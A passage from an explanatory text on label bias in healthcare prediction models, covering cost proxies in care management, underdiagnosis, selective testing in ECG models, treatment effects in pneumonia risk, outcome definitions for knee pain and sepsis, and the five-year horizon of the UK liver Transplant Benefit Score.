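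Rode and Leida suggest that the models avoided bias partly because they did not use past spending as an input. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the survey model also left out past spending and was still biased. Another possible reason is that the lower spending for Black people that caused the bias at the hospital did not appear in Milliman's data. The matched groups had almost the same number of recorded conditions, 9.4 for Black people and 9.3 for White people, but spending was higher for Black people, at $978 a month compared with $915.

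Access to care may be more equal under Medicare. Many Black patients' illnesses may also never have appeared in the claims, in which case both the scores and the test would have missed them. Rode and Leida acknowledge that they could not account for undiagnosed conditions. Unlike Obermeyer's team, they had no blood tests or blood pressure readings to check the claims against.

### Is cutting costs a legitimate aim?

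A health system may run a care programme to save money, and Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice to predict cost reasonable. The Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. On this view, the algorithm worked as intended, and the gap in illness should be addressed through some other policy.

However, total cost is a poor target even for saving money. Care management mainly prevents crises that put people in hospital, and it tends to increase spending on primary care and help at home. A patient who needs a planned operation may have very high costs that a nurse cannot reduce. Avoidable cost is closer to what the programme can change, and the group selected by the model that predicted it was 21.0% Black, compared with 14.1% for the model that predicted total cost. Much of the disparity therefore came from using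 a label that was also poorly suited to saving money.

A health system with a purely financial aim would still have to be open about it. The algorithm's stated purpose was to find patients with complex health needs, and the hospital used it for that. Obermeyer told the US Senate in 2024 that many vendors still described cost predictions as predictions of "health risks" or "health needs". Buyers who read such a description have no reason to look for a difference between cost and health need.

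### Need is not the same as benefit

A programme does the most good by choosing the patients it will help most, who are not always the sickest. In an invented example, one patient has a 60% chance of going into hospital, which nurse visits would reduce to 55%. Another has a 30% chance, which the visits would reduce to 15%. A model that ranks patients by need would put the first patient ahead, although the visits would reduce the second patient's risk by three times as many percentage points.

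Let Y₀ be a patient's outcome without the programme, such as the number of hospital stays, and let Y₁ be the outcome with it. The expected benefit for patients with features X is E[Y₀ − Y₁ | X], while need is closer to E[Y₀ | X], the expected outcome without the programme. Ranking patients by need gives the same order as ranking them by benefit only if benefit rises steadily with need. Health systems assume that it does because they can then predict need, which is easier than estimating the programme's causal effect.

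Obermeyer and colleagues stated this assumption but did not test it. They showed that the algorithm ranked Black patients too low for their level of illness, but not that the patients a better label would add to the programme would benefit more than those it would remove. If a nurse could not help some very ill patients, the group that would benefit most could have a different racial make-up from any group in the table.

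The objection also applies to the cost label, which assumes that patients with higher spending will benefit more from the programme, just as an illness label assumes that sicker patients will. Many of the patients whom the algorithm ranked too low also had problems that better care can control, such as high blood pressure and poorly managed diabetes, so they would plausibly benefit. Only a comparison of similar patients with and without the programme could show how much. Where places are scarce, a health system could allocate some of them at random among eligible patients and measure the difference.

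### Diagnosis counts also depend on access

A count of diagnosed conditions is also a proxy for health need, because patients have to see a doctor to get a diagnosis. If Black patients have less access to care, their records will omit some of their illnesses, just as their bills understate their needs.

This problem probably led the study to understate its main finding. If doctors had missed more conditions in Black patients, the true gap at the 97th percentile would have been wider than the recorded 4.8 conditions against 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure and laboratory results, which support the finding without relying on diagnosis codes, although patients must still visit a clinic to have these measurements.

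Underdiagnosis is a more serious problem for the remedy, because a model trained to predict the number of diagnosed conditions will learn to give low scores to people whose conditions nobody has diagnosed. Singh found signs of underdiagnosis in the national survey. In the group the model flagged for hospital and emergency use, White people had more diagnosed conditions than Black people (4.76 versus 4.31), but Black people rated their physical health about the same and their mental health slightly worse. Self-ratings do not require a diagnosis, so they offer a partial check.

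Access to care can also distort hospital use as a measure of need. People who struggle to see a regular doctor may go to an emergency department instead, so this label could overstate their illness relative to that of people with good primary care. It also misses sick people who use neither. Another drawback of counting conditions is that it treats mild arthritis and heart failure as equal.

### Where the algorithm's errors fall

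Obermeyer's team could not publish patients' records, but it released synthetic data, artificial records that imitate the statistical patterns of the originals. Other researchers have used this data to study, for example, how models of similar accuracy can select different patients. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) used it to identify which kinds of patients the algorithm got wrong.

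A score can underestimate a group's illness in two ways. The group may include more patients of a type whose illness the score underestimates whatever group they belong to, or the score may underestimate illness more in members of the group than in otherwise similar patients. A comparison of group averages combines both effects.

Modenesi and colleagues sorted patients into five "pockets" based on the features that predicted how many chronic conditions they had. They trained many decision trees to make that prediction and grouped patients whom the trees often placed together. They did not use race or sex to form the pockets. They also converted the commercial score from a ranking by cost into a predicted number of conditions, and measured its errors on data they had not used to build the pockets.

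The converted score was accurate on average, with 1.35 conditions predicted and 1.36 observed, but it was wrong in every subgroup. For patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, who made up a third of the data, it predicted 0.78 too few conditions. In the four healthier subgroups it predicted between 0.19 and 0.72 too many, so the errors cancelled out in the overall average.

The score showed both kinds of bias. The pocket where it underestimated illness for both Black and White patients contained 49% of Black patients' records and 33% of White patients'. Within that pocket, it underestimated the number of conditions by 0.61 more for Black patients than for White patients. Two other pockets also had significant gaps between Black and White patients.

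Raising the scores of everyone in the high-blood-pressure pocket would help Black patients disproportionately, because more of them are in it, but it would still leave them behind White patients in the same pocket. To see whether a different label would reduce that gap, the researchers trained two otherwise identical linear models, one to predict cost and the other the number of conditions. Compared with the cost model, the health model reduced the gap between Black and White patients by 0.47 conditions overall and by 0.36 within the pocket. It had no detectable racial gap within any pocket, although a small overall gap of 0.13 remained.

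The comparison also showed a difference by sex, which the original study had not examined. The new cost model overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, while the health model had no detectable gap. The commercial score's gap was only 0.11, so the problem may be mostly specific to the new cost model.

These results support the original explanation of how the label caused the bias, but they are not an independent replication. The data are artificial and do not link each patient's records across years. The results therefore apply to the released dataset and may not match the errors among the hospital's real patients.

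### What changed in the industry

In 2019, New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth to stop using the algorithm or provide evidence against the study's findings, Fierce Healthcare reported. The same year, Senator Ron Wyden's office announced letters asking two federal agencies and five large health companies what they were doing about bias (*Wyden, Booker Demand Answers on Biased Health Care Algorithms*). Obermeyer and others later turned the study's approach into a practical guide, the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*.

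It is much less clear what happened to the products. Obermeyer worked unpaid with the manufacturer's technical staff to rebuild the algorithm. At a hearing in February 2024, he testified that he did not know whether the company was selling the new version or the original (Senate Finance Committee, *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care*, 2026). He added that none of the companies behind such algorithms had publicly disavowed predicting cost for this purpose. In his written testimony, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) said that many of the biased algorithms were still in use.

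Wyden suggested at the hearing that biased algorithms might still affect 100 million patients. Obermeyer agreed that health systems were still using cost predictors but did not confirm the number. His statement was a well-informed researcher's judgement rather than a count of products. A vendor could have changed its label without announcing it, and a hospital could have bought a cost model but used it only for budgeting.

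At least one large programme uses a label other than cost. Maryland's primary care programme gives Medicare patients a monthly score for their risk of an avoidable hospital event. Goetschius, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating a Predictive Model of Avoidable Hospital Events*, found no evidence of meaningful bias by race or sex in the model.

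## What if the label records the care given rather than the disease?

Predicting chronic conditions instead of spending brought more Black patients into the top group of the care management model, but a condition enters a patient's records only after a doctor has diagnosed it. Most clinical labels depend in some way on the care patients receive, even when they name a disease or a death. Doctors may miss a disease or test only some of the people who could have it, and their treatment may prevent the outcome a developer wants to predict. Any of these can make sick patients look healthy in the data used to train a model, even if the hospital has correctly recorded all the care it gave.

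### Diseases that doctors miss

Suppose that doctors never diagnose a disease in someone who does not have it. Everyone with a recorded diagnosis is then ill, and for patients with features x in group g:

P(recorded | x, g) = P(ill | x, g) × d(x, g)

The detection rate, d(x, g), is the share of ill patients of that kind whom doctors diagnose. A model trained on diagnoses estimates the left-hand side of the equation, but clinicians usually want to know P(ill | x, g).

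In an invented example, groups A and B each have 1,000 patients with the same features, and 100 people in each group have the disease. Doctors diagnose 90 of them in A and 60 in B. A model trained on these diagnoses that uses group membership will predict a risk of 9% in A and 6% in B. These predictions are perfectly calibrated to the records, but the true risk is 10% in both groups. If a clinic screens everyone with a predicted risk of at least 8%, it will screen all of group A and nobody in group B. It would still screen nobody in B if 120 people there had the disease and doctors diagnosed the same 60% of them, because the model would predict a risk of only 7.2% for what would then be the sicker group.

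Low detection does less damage when it is the same in both groups. If doctors found 75% of cases in each, the model would predict 7.5% for everyone, and the clinic could compensate by lowering its threshold from 8% to 6%. Leaving out group membership would also give 7.5% here, and *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that dropping an input can help when the label is biased.

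Many diagnoses are missed because nobody ordered a test. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, describe datasets in which untested patients count as negative and doctors test one group less readily than another at the same level of risk. The label becomes biased when the less-tested group has more missed cases. If none of the untested patients has the disease, counting them as negative is correct. A model trained on a biased label may make the problem worse, because clinicians who trust its low risk predictions will order even fewer tests for that group, and fewer of its cases will enter the data for the next model.

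Diabetes is a useful test case because the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, run by the US government, tests participants' blood and asks whether a doctor has ever diagnosed them with diabetes. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) used data on about 18,000 adults from 2011 to 2018. They trained a model to predict a doctor's diagnosis from age, body mass index and race or ethnicity. They compared its predictions with a fuller label, which counted people as diabetic if they had a diagnosis or a positive blood test.

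The model underestimated diabetes risk in every group, but most for Black, Asian and Hispanic people. It did so even though its inputs included race and ethnicity, which let it fit each group's diagnosis rate. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest that unequal access to care is part of the cause, since Black patients tend to see primary care doctors less often than White patients with similar health. They cite research suggesting that people benefit from screening once their risk exceeds 1.5%, so an underestimate near that level could keep someone from getting a test that would have helped them.

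A hospital that has only diagnoses and the usual features cannot work out its detection rate. If it records the disease in 6% of a group, perhaps 10% are ill and doctors find 60% of them, or perhaps 6% are ill and doctors find them all. Data on more patients would not show which is true. To correct the predictions, developers need either a measurement that does not depend on who sees a doctor, like the survey's blood test, or an assumption about how detection works.

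*Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) takes the second approach with data from the same survey. Its statistical model assumes that people without health insurance must have more severe symptoms before they get a diagnosis, and adjusts their risk accordingly. The assumption is plausible, and the survey measured blood sugar, so the adjusted predictions could be checked against actual disease. Routine hospital records don't allow this check, because people without a diagnosis often haven't had a blood test.

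### Using the stage of disease to estimate delay

About 30% of people in England with type 2 diabetes or high blood pressure are undiagnosed, according to Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026) in *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*. They try to estimate how often disease is detected from two further kinds of record, negative test results and the stage of the disease at diagnosis. Their example is chronic kidney disease, which has no symptoms at first and gets worse over time, so if doctors test one group less often, they will tend to find the disease later in that group, at a more advanced stage.

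The method uses a hidden Markov model, which describes how something unobserved changes over time and what evidence it leaves. In the model, a person has no kidney disease, early disease or late disease in each six-month period, and can get worse but not better. Only a test reveals the stage, and the chance of having a test depends on the stage and on characteristics such as age, sex and diabetes. Software finds the rates of illness, progression and testing that best fit the recorded results.

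The researchers then estimate how likely each undiagnosed person would have been to receive a diagnosis if doctors had tested them as often as a well-monitored reference group. They use these estimates to change some negative labels to positive, and train an ordinary prediction model on the new labels. The calculation changes only the testing rate, so if one group really has more kidney disease, the model should still predict a higher risk for that group.

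They first tried the method on simulated patients, whose true disease status they knew. They measured errors with the ratio of observed to expected cases, which is above 1 when a model predicts too few. In the underdiagnosed group, the ratio was 1.34 for an ordinary model, 1.30 for one that left out group membership, and 1.01 for the corrected model. When the simulated tests missed some cases, the corrected model's ratio rose to 1.20, still better than the ordinary model's 1.33.

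The real data came from 123,460 participants with usable primary care records in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Doctors diagnosed 3,524 of them with chronic kidney disease within five years, about four in five at a late stage. Diabetes had by far the largest effect on testing. In any six-month period, the odds of having the urine test were about ten times as high for people with diabetes as for otherwise similar people without it.

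Women had 31% lower odds of a test than men, but the odds were 49% higher for people who were not White and 11% higher for people in the most deprived fifth of areas. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues suspect that patients in the latter two groups had other illnesses, missing from the analysis, that led doctors to test them more. A developer who assumed that disadvantaged groups always get fewer tests could therefore correct the predictions in the wrong direction.

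The ordinary model had a ratio of 1.55 for people without diabetes and 1.13 for people with it. Removing sex, ethnicity and deprivation from the inputs changed neither figure. The corrected model had a ratio of 1.01 in both groups, but the "observed" cases in these ratios include those that the hidden Markov model added. The figure of 1.01 therefore shows only that the prediction model fitted the corrected labels. Nobody tested the undiagnosed participants to check whether those labels were right. Earlier studies give the labels some support, because they produced similar estimates of how long early disease takes to become late (about four years) and of the share of cases that doctors diagnose (a little over half).

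The correction also relies on the disease progressing at the same speed in everyone. A late diagnosis can mean that doctors were slow to test or that the disease progressed quickly. In a simulation where the disease progressed faster in the underdiagnosed group, the corrected model overestimated that group's risk, with a ratio of 0.90. Slow testing and fast progression are hard to tell apart in routine records, but a hospital could check by testing a random sample of undiagnosed people.

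### Outcomes known only for tested patients

Developers can leave untested patients out of the data instead of counting them as negative. The labels may then be accurate for everyone who remains, but they are selective labels, meaning outcomes known only for patients whom clinicians chose to test or treat. This flaw led one team to abandon its coeliac disease model.

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) studies this problem in acute coronary syndrome, a sudden fall in blood flow to the heart that includes heart attacks and unstable angina. Doctors confirm it by catheterisation, in which they pass a thin tube into the heart's arteries. They choose patients for the procedure based partly on an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, and partly on symptoms and blood tests. Some cases show up clearly on an ECG,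 while others may not show up at all.

A model that sees only the ECG can learn a false pattern from such patients. Suppose 1,000 people have a normal ECG. Of these, 100 have disease that an ECG cannot show, and 50 have disease that it can show, but too faintly for the ECG to look abnormal. Doctors catheterise 80 of the first 100, because their symptoms are worrying, but only 10% of everyone else in this group. Another 1,000 people have an abnormal ECG. Of these, 100 have disease that an ECG cannot show and 300 have disease that it can. Doctors catheterise 90% of this second group, whatever their other symptoms.

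| ECG | All patients with disease | Tested patients with disease | Untested patients with disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 150 of 1,000 (15%) | 85 of 170 (50%) | 65 of 830 (8%) |
| Abnormal | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 360 of 900 (40%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |

A model trained on the tested patients would learn that a normal ECG signals a higher risk than an abnormal one. This is true for those patients because doctors rarely catheterise someone with a normal ECG unless something else is wrong, but an abnormal ECG signals the higher risk among untested patients.

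In symbols, let S = 1 if doctors test the patient, and let U = 1 if the patient has disease that the ECG cannot show. Let π be the share of all patients with such disease, which is the same whatever the ECG looks like. For patients with ECG x, let a(x) be the chance of a test if U = 1, and b(x) the chance if U = 0. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence changes a probability, gives the odds of hidden disease among tested patients:

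P(U = 1 | x, S = 1) / P(U = 0 | x, S = 1) = π / (1 − π) × a(x) / b(x)

In the example, a/b is 8 for a normal ECG (0.8 ÷ 0.1) and 1 for an abnormal one. Testing therefore raises the odds of hidden disease eightfold among patients with normal ECGs but doesn't change the odds among patients with abnormal ECGs.

Schubert and colleagues looked for this effect in real patients, using data from the emergency department of an urban academic hospital. They further trained three existing ECG models on patients who had catheterisation, to predict who would receive a stent or bypass surgery within ten days. Among catheterised patients, the models' AUCs were between 0.740 and 0.770. They then applied the models to 42,671 patients who had neither catheterisation nor a stress test. Nobody knew which of these patients had the disease, so they checked who had a major cardiac event, such as a heart attack,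 or died within 30 days. The AUCs for these events were between 0.381 and 0.478, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

That comparison changed both the patients and the outcome, so it cannot alone show that selective testing caused the failure. A further experiment kept both the same and varied only the training label. The researchers trained models on ECGs from 13,589 patients in Chongqing, China, who had all had their heart arteries imaged, and applied the models to the untested patients at the first hospital.

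| Label used in training | AUC for 30-day cardiac events in untested patients |
|---|---|
| Heart attack with a blocked artery | 0.709 |
| Heart attack with a characteristic ECG pattern (STEMI) | 0.693 |
| Heart attack without that pattern (NSTEMI) | 0.680 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.517 |
| Unstable angina | 0.310 |

Unstable angina often does not show up on an ECG, and it made up 70% of the acute coronary syndrome cases in the training data. Among untested patients, 5.7% of the tenth with the highest scores for unstable angina had a cardiac event, compared with 34.3% of the tenth with the lowest scores. The acute coronary syndrome label combined this reversed pattern with the useful pattern from heart attacks, and the resulting model was barely better than chance.

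Selective testing may not explain all of the reversal. About 15% of the Chongqing ECGs came from patients with heart attacks, who would have been labelled negative for unstable angina. The angina model may therefore have learned partly to tell angina from heart attacks, which would give low scores to some of the patients at highest risk. Its AUC for cardiac events was also below chance among catheterised patients, at 0.402. The researchers' simulation is clearer evidence for the effect of selective testing because it did not mix the two conditions. In the simulation, the ranking reversed only when testing was strongly selective and a large share of cases were invisible to the model.

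The study reports no results by race, sex or any other demographic group, so it does not show that selective testing harms one group more than another, but it suggests how this could happen. If doctors required more alarming symptoms before testing women with normal ECGs than before testing men, a/b would differ between the sexes, and so would the false pattern. An audit of the tested patients alone could miss this. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that when a measure of fairness depends on outcomes, the gap between groups among people with known outcomes is a flawed estimate of the gap in the whole population. Comparing how many people a model selects from each group does not require outcomes, but it does not show whether the model selects the right people.

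One common remedy is to give more weight in training to tested patients who resemble untested ones. This requires two assumptions, which *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (Liu, Wang and Altman, 2026) states formally. First, among patients with the same values of the variables that drove selection, those selected must not differ systematically from the rest in their features or outcomes. Second, every kind of patient in the population must have some chance of being in the data.

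Developers can partly test the second assumption with ordinary data by checking whether any kind of patient is missing from the tested group. They cannot test the first this way, because they would need the outcomes of untested patients. The first assumption is also unlikely to hold when doctors act on information missing from the records. In a version of the ECG simulation, the AUC among untested patients was 0.378 when the weighting used only the ECG, and 0.638 when it also used the symptoms behind the doctors' decisions.

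A model trained only on disease that the ECG could show also reached 0.638, although its risk estimates were less accurate because they left out the other cases. That approach needs labels that separate the types of disease, but not a record of why doctors tested each patient. Developers who have neither can estimate how bad the problem might be. Liu and colleagues use basic statistics about the whole population to calculate a worst-case error for it when developers have identified only some of the causes of selection. Their calculation still relies on both assumptions, and uses an algorithm to guess the remaining causes.

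### Treatment that changes the outcome

A label can be correct for every patient and still measure the wrong thing. In 1995, Rich Caruana, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was on a team building models to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The label was whether the patient died. His neural network predicted deaths well, with an AUC of 0.86. But another program, which generated readable rules from the same data, produced a rule that asthma lowered a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

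Doctors told the team that asthma patients with pneumonia probably died less often because they considered the combination dangerous and often sent these patients straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved many of them. Tal uses the case as an example of target specification bias. The death counts were accurate, but the doctors wanted to know who would be in danger if every patient received the same care.

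Suppose 15% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die with ordinary care, but they receive intensive care, which reduces this to 6%. Other patients all receive ordinary care, and 10% of them die. An accurate model would predict a 6% risk for the asthma patients and 10% for the others. A hospital that used these predictions to decide whom to send home would send the asthma patients first, even though their low risk depends on the intensive care they get by staying. In the earlier notation for the care programme, the hospital needs E[Y₀ | X], the expected outcome without the extra care, but the asthma patients' labels record Y₁, the outcome with it.

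The care programme itself could create the same problem. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) describes a "prediction paradox" in which some of the sickest patients miss out on a programme because their predicted outcomes already include its benefit.

Better care made a group look safer in the pneumonia case, but worse care can be just as harmful to a model's predictions because it makes a group look more likely to die. Some models help doctors decide when further treatment is futile. If hospitals have treated one group badly, more of its members will have died, and a model trained on those deaths will make treating similar patients look less worthwhile. Tal cites Jessica Paulus and David Kent, who argue that such a model should predict death under ideal care.

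Tal distinguishes this bias from an ordinary error in a label, such as a test that misses a tumour, and from the use of a proxy like cost. Cost is a different kind of thing from illness, so developers can improve matters by choosing a label closer to illness. A label that records actual deaths is already the same kind of thing as death under equal care, but no hospital can record who would die under equal care. Tal compares the problem to timekeeping. The official definition of the second refers to an undisturbed caesium atom, which no laboratory can produce, so physicists estimate how far each atomic clock departs from that ideal. Tal wants developers to report a model's accuracy with a similar estimate of how far the labels are from what doctors want to know.

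The common claim that fairness reduces accuracy also depends on the label used to measure accuracy. Raising the predicted risk of asthma patients would make the pneumonia model fit its labels less well, but it would bring the predictions closer to what doctors wanted to know and give priority to patients in greater danger. A manager who wanted to forecast deaths under the hospital's existing practice would still need the original predictions.

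Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, place such problems in a single causal diagram. It distinguishes the features in the data, the information that only the human decision-maker has, the decision, the outcome that people care about, and the label that stands in for it. They identify five sources of bias in a label, all of which could occur in the pneumonia case:

- Measurement error occurs when the label differs systematically from the outcome of interest. For example, the hospital's records might leave out patients who died at home.
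- Intervention effects occur when the decision changes the outcome, as intensive care did.
- Selective labels mean that the outcome is known only under the decision that doctors made. The hospital knows what happened to an admitted patient, but not what would have happened at home.
- Selection bias occurs when patients' characteristics influenced past decisions, as asthma did.
- Confounding occurs when something missing from the data affected both the decision and the outcome. A doctor might have noticed that a patient was struggling to breathe but not written it down.

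The framework also explains why ordinary testing does not catch these faults. Guerdan and colleagues divide model building into two steps. In the measurement step, developers decide how the recorded data represent the outcome of interest, and in the prediction step they train a model to predict the resulting label. They can test the prediction step on held-out patients, but not the measurement step, because nobody has observed the outcome of interest for those patients either. A model that predicted every recorded death perfectly would still give asthma patients a low risk. Researchers often skip the measurement step. Of 72 experiments on people making decisions with the help of predictions, 66 treated the label as equivalent to the outcome of interest and ignored any effect of decisions on outcomes.

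Estimating what would have happened under different care requires assumptions like those for selective labels. The data must include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, and similar patients must have received different treatments. Developers can check the second assumption by looking at who received what. If nearly every pneumonia patient with asthma went to intensive care, the data contain almost no examples of how such patients fare without it. More data from the same hospital would not help, because its doctors would keep treating these patients the same way. Developers cannot fully check the first assumption, because they cannot use the records to rule out an unrecorded influence on both treatment and outcome.

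A trial that assigned care at random could measure the effect directly, but doctors would have to withhold intensive care from some patients they believed were in danger. For the pneumonia models, the team relied on medical knowledge instead. The neural network's high AUC had not revealed the problem, which came to light because doctors could read the other program's rule about asthma and recognise it as a result of their own care.

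## How do the scale, the cut-off and the time horizon decide who counts as sick?

Even if doctors tested everyone for a disease and treated everyone alike, developers would still have to define what to predict. They would have to choose a scale to grade the illness, a cut-off above which a patient counts as ill, and a period over which to count outcomes. These choices can make a label favour some patients even when it is accurate for every patient.

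### Grading a knee by damage or by pain

Osteoarthritis of the knee, in which the joint gradually breaks down, affects 10% of men and 13% of women over 60 in the United States. Radiologists often grade it from X-rays on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4 and dates from research on white British patients in the 1950s. Black patients report much more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. The extra pain might have causes outside the knee, such as stress or isolation, or it might come from damage that the scale leaves out. The cause matters for treatment because surgery addresses only problems inside the knee.

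Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network to test these explanations. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* treats their study as a new kind of project because they built an algorithm specifically to remedy a health disparity. The team used X-rays from 4,172 Americans who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. The patients had also answered a survey about pain during everyday movements, which gave each knee a score from 0 (the worst pain) to 100.

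The label was the pain score, and the network's only input was the X-ray. The researchers tested it on 1,295 patients whom they had kept out of training. They then compared its predictions with the radiologists' grades, using a regression of this form:

Pain = a + b × group + c × severity

Here b is the gap in average pain between two groups of patients with equally severe knee damage. If a severity measure captures the physical causes of the gap, adding it to the regression should bring b closer to zero.

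| Groups compared | Gap in pain score | Gap after adjusting for radiologists' grade | Gap after adjusting for the network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and non-Black patients | 10.6 | 9.7 (9% smaller) | 6.1 (43% smaller) |
| Income below and above $50,000 | 4.2 | 3.5 (16% smaller) | 2.9 (32% smaller) |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 (8% smaller) | 3.7 (30% smaller) |

The improvement came from the label as well as the technology. When the researchers trained a network of the same design to predict the radiologists' grades, it reproduced them closely, so its predictions would have had the same omissions as the grades.

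Training on pain scores reduced the racial gap even when the data were unrepresentative, but it helped much more when they were diverse. A network trained without any Black patients reduced the gap 2.3 times as much as the radiologists' grades did, while networks trained on equally large but diverse sets of patients reduced it 4.9 times as much on average.

### Does reported pain measure the knee?

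Pain depends on more than the state of a joint. Stress and isolation can make the same damage hurt more, and people may rate the same pain differently on a survey. A surgeon who relied on reported pain alone might operate on a knee that was not the main cause of the pain.

The network received only the X-ray, with no information about the patient's stress or survey answers. But an X-ray can also reflect things such as body weight, and the network might have learned to recognise Black patients' knees and predict more pain for them. To check for this, the researchers adjusted for race, income and education. Each extra point of predicted pain went with 0.94 extra points of reported pain before the adjustment and 0.83 after it. When they adjusted instead for factors such as age, body mass index, past injuries and the clinic that took the X-ray, the figure was 0.77. The network also predicted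 pain better than the radiologists' grades did within every racial, income and education group.

These checks make it unlikely that the network's score merely reflected who the patients were, but the researchers could not identify which features of the knee it used. The score explained only 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grades, so it would be a poor substitute for asking a patient how much a knee hurts. The score also left more than half of the racial gap unexplained. That part could come from outside the knee, or from damage that an X-ray does not show.

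### Where "severe" begins

Doctors often turn a scale into a yes-or-no decision by choosing a cut-off. The researchers simulated a rule under which a knee qualified for possible replacement if it had severe pain (a score of 86.1 or lower) and a radiologist's grade of at least 3. They then replaced the grade with the network's score and set the cut-off so that the same number of knees counted as severely damaged.

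The share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% with the radiologists' grades to 22% with the network's score. The share of Black patients' knees that were in severe pain but did not qualify fell from 51% to 40%. For patients with lower incomes, the share that qualified rose only from 10% to 13%.

The simulation shows which patients would cross the cut-off, but it doesn't show whether surgery would help them. The researchers did not observe surgeons' decisions or follow patients who had operations because of the new score. Patients with higher grades are more likely to receive a knee replacement, but no trial had shown that the benefit depends on how the knee looks on an X-ray.

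Sepsis is harder to define because no single test can confirm it. Under a definition from the early 1990s, a patient had sepsis if they had an infection and at least two of four signs: an abnormal temperature, a fast pulse, fast breathing and an abnormal white blood cell count. In 2016, an international group replaced this with a definition that requires an infection and signs of failing organs. Doctors measure organ failure with the SOFA score, which gives points for problems with the lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys. A patient with an infection has sepsis if their score rises by two points or more.

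A young adult with a throat infection, a fever and a fast pulse meets the older definition but not the newer one. An older patient with pneumonia who is confused and has a low platelet count, but has no fever or fast pulse, may meet only the newer definition. A developer who switches definitions changes which patients the model learns to flag.

Changing the definition of sepsis can also change whether a model appears fair. In an invented example, a hospital's alert goes off for infected patients who have at least two of the four signs in the older definition. The hospital has 50 younger and 50 older patients with an infection and failing organs, all of whom have sepsis by the 2016 definition. The alert catches 45 of the younger patients (90%) but only 30 of the older ones (60%), since serious infections in older people often cause no fever. By the older definition, it catches every case in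 both groups, because the alert and the label use the same signs.

Access to care can also affect the newer sepsis label. The label depends on a rise in the SOFA score, and doctors may assume a starting score of zero if they know of no earlier organ problems. Suppose two patients have an infection and the same long-standing kidney disease, which is worth two points. One patient's records show the disease, so the starting score already includes those points and there is no rise. The other has rarely seen a doctor and has no record of the disease, so the same two points are treated as new and the patient is labelled as having sepsis. A model trained on such labels could overestimate the risk of sepsis for people with little earlier care.

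These sepsis examples show how a definition can shift the labels, but they don't show how often this happens to any group. Schubert and colleagues' ECG models ranged from useful to worse than guessing, depending on which heart condition served as the label, and that experiment also has no results by demographic group.

### How a five-year limit affects younger liver patients

Since March 2018, the UK has used the Transplant Benefit Score to match many donated livers to adult patients. The score applies to patients with chronic liver disease or liver cancer, and to livers from donors whose brains have stopped working. About half of donor livers come from people whose hearts have stopped, and doctors at the nearest transplant centre decide who gets those, according to the British Liver Trust, a charity.

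The score compares how long a patient would live with and without the liver on offer. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the scheme, explained the calculation in a presentation to hospital staff. A statistical model uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor to draw two survival curves. Let S₁(t) be the chance that the patient is alive after t years with the transplant, and S₀(t) the chance without it. The score is the area between the curves over five years:

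TBS = ∫₀⁵ [S₁(t) − S₀(t)] dt

The area under each curve is the average number of years such a patient would live during the next five. Anything that happens after five years does not affect the score.

In an invented example with known lifespans, a younger patient would live 4 years without a transplant and 30 with one. An older patient would live 1 year without one and 10 with one. Which patient benefits more depends on how many years the score counts.

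| Years counted | Younger patient's benefit | Older patient's benefit | Who comes first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 − 4 = 1 year | 5 − 1 = 4 years | Older patient |
| 10 | 10 − 4 = 6 years | 10 − 1 = 9 years | Older patient |
| 15 | 15 − 4 = 11 years | 10 − 1 = 9 years | Younger patient |
| Whole life | 30 − 4 = 26 years | 10 − 1 = 9 years | Younger patient |

With a limit of H years, a patient's benefit cannot exceed H minus the years they would live without a transplant during that period. The limit therefore penalises patients whose disease would take several years to kill them, many of whom are young. Doubling the limit to ten years would not change the order in this example.

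Researchers found the same pattern when they modelled the real score. They combined synthetic data with the records of patients whom Scotland's liver transplant unit assessed between 2002 and 2023. The two age groups they compared were equally ill by UKELD, a British measure of liver disease that uses blood tests, with a median score of 56 in each.

| Median prediction, in days | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
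|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Survival with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Five years is 1,826 days, so a younger patient with the median survival of 861 days without a transplant could score at most 965, even if the operation guaranteed survival for all five years. This is well below the older group's median of 1,317.

The limit also makes transplants look about equally successful in both groups, because most patients in each survive for five years. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues conclude that the score mainly measures how soon someone would die without a transplant. The scheme's developers had wanted to account for survival after the operation as well.

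The developers based the score on five-year survival for a practical reason, as with the choice of credit scores at CarCorp, because those data were readily available and longer follow-up was not. Narayanan and colleagues quote a patient group that warned in 2015, three years before the scheme began, that a five-year limit would understate the benefit to younger people.

### Would a longer limit be fairer?

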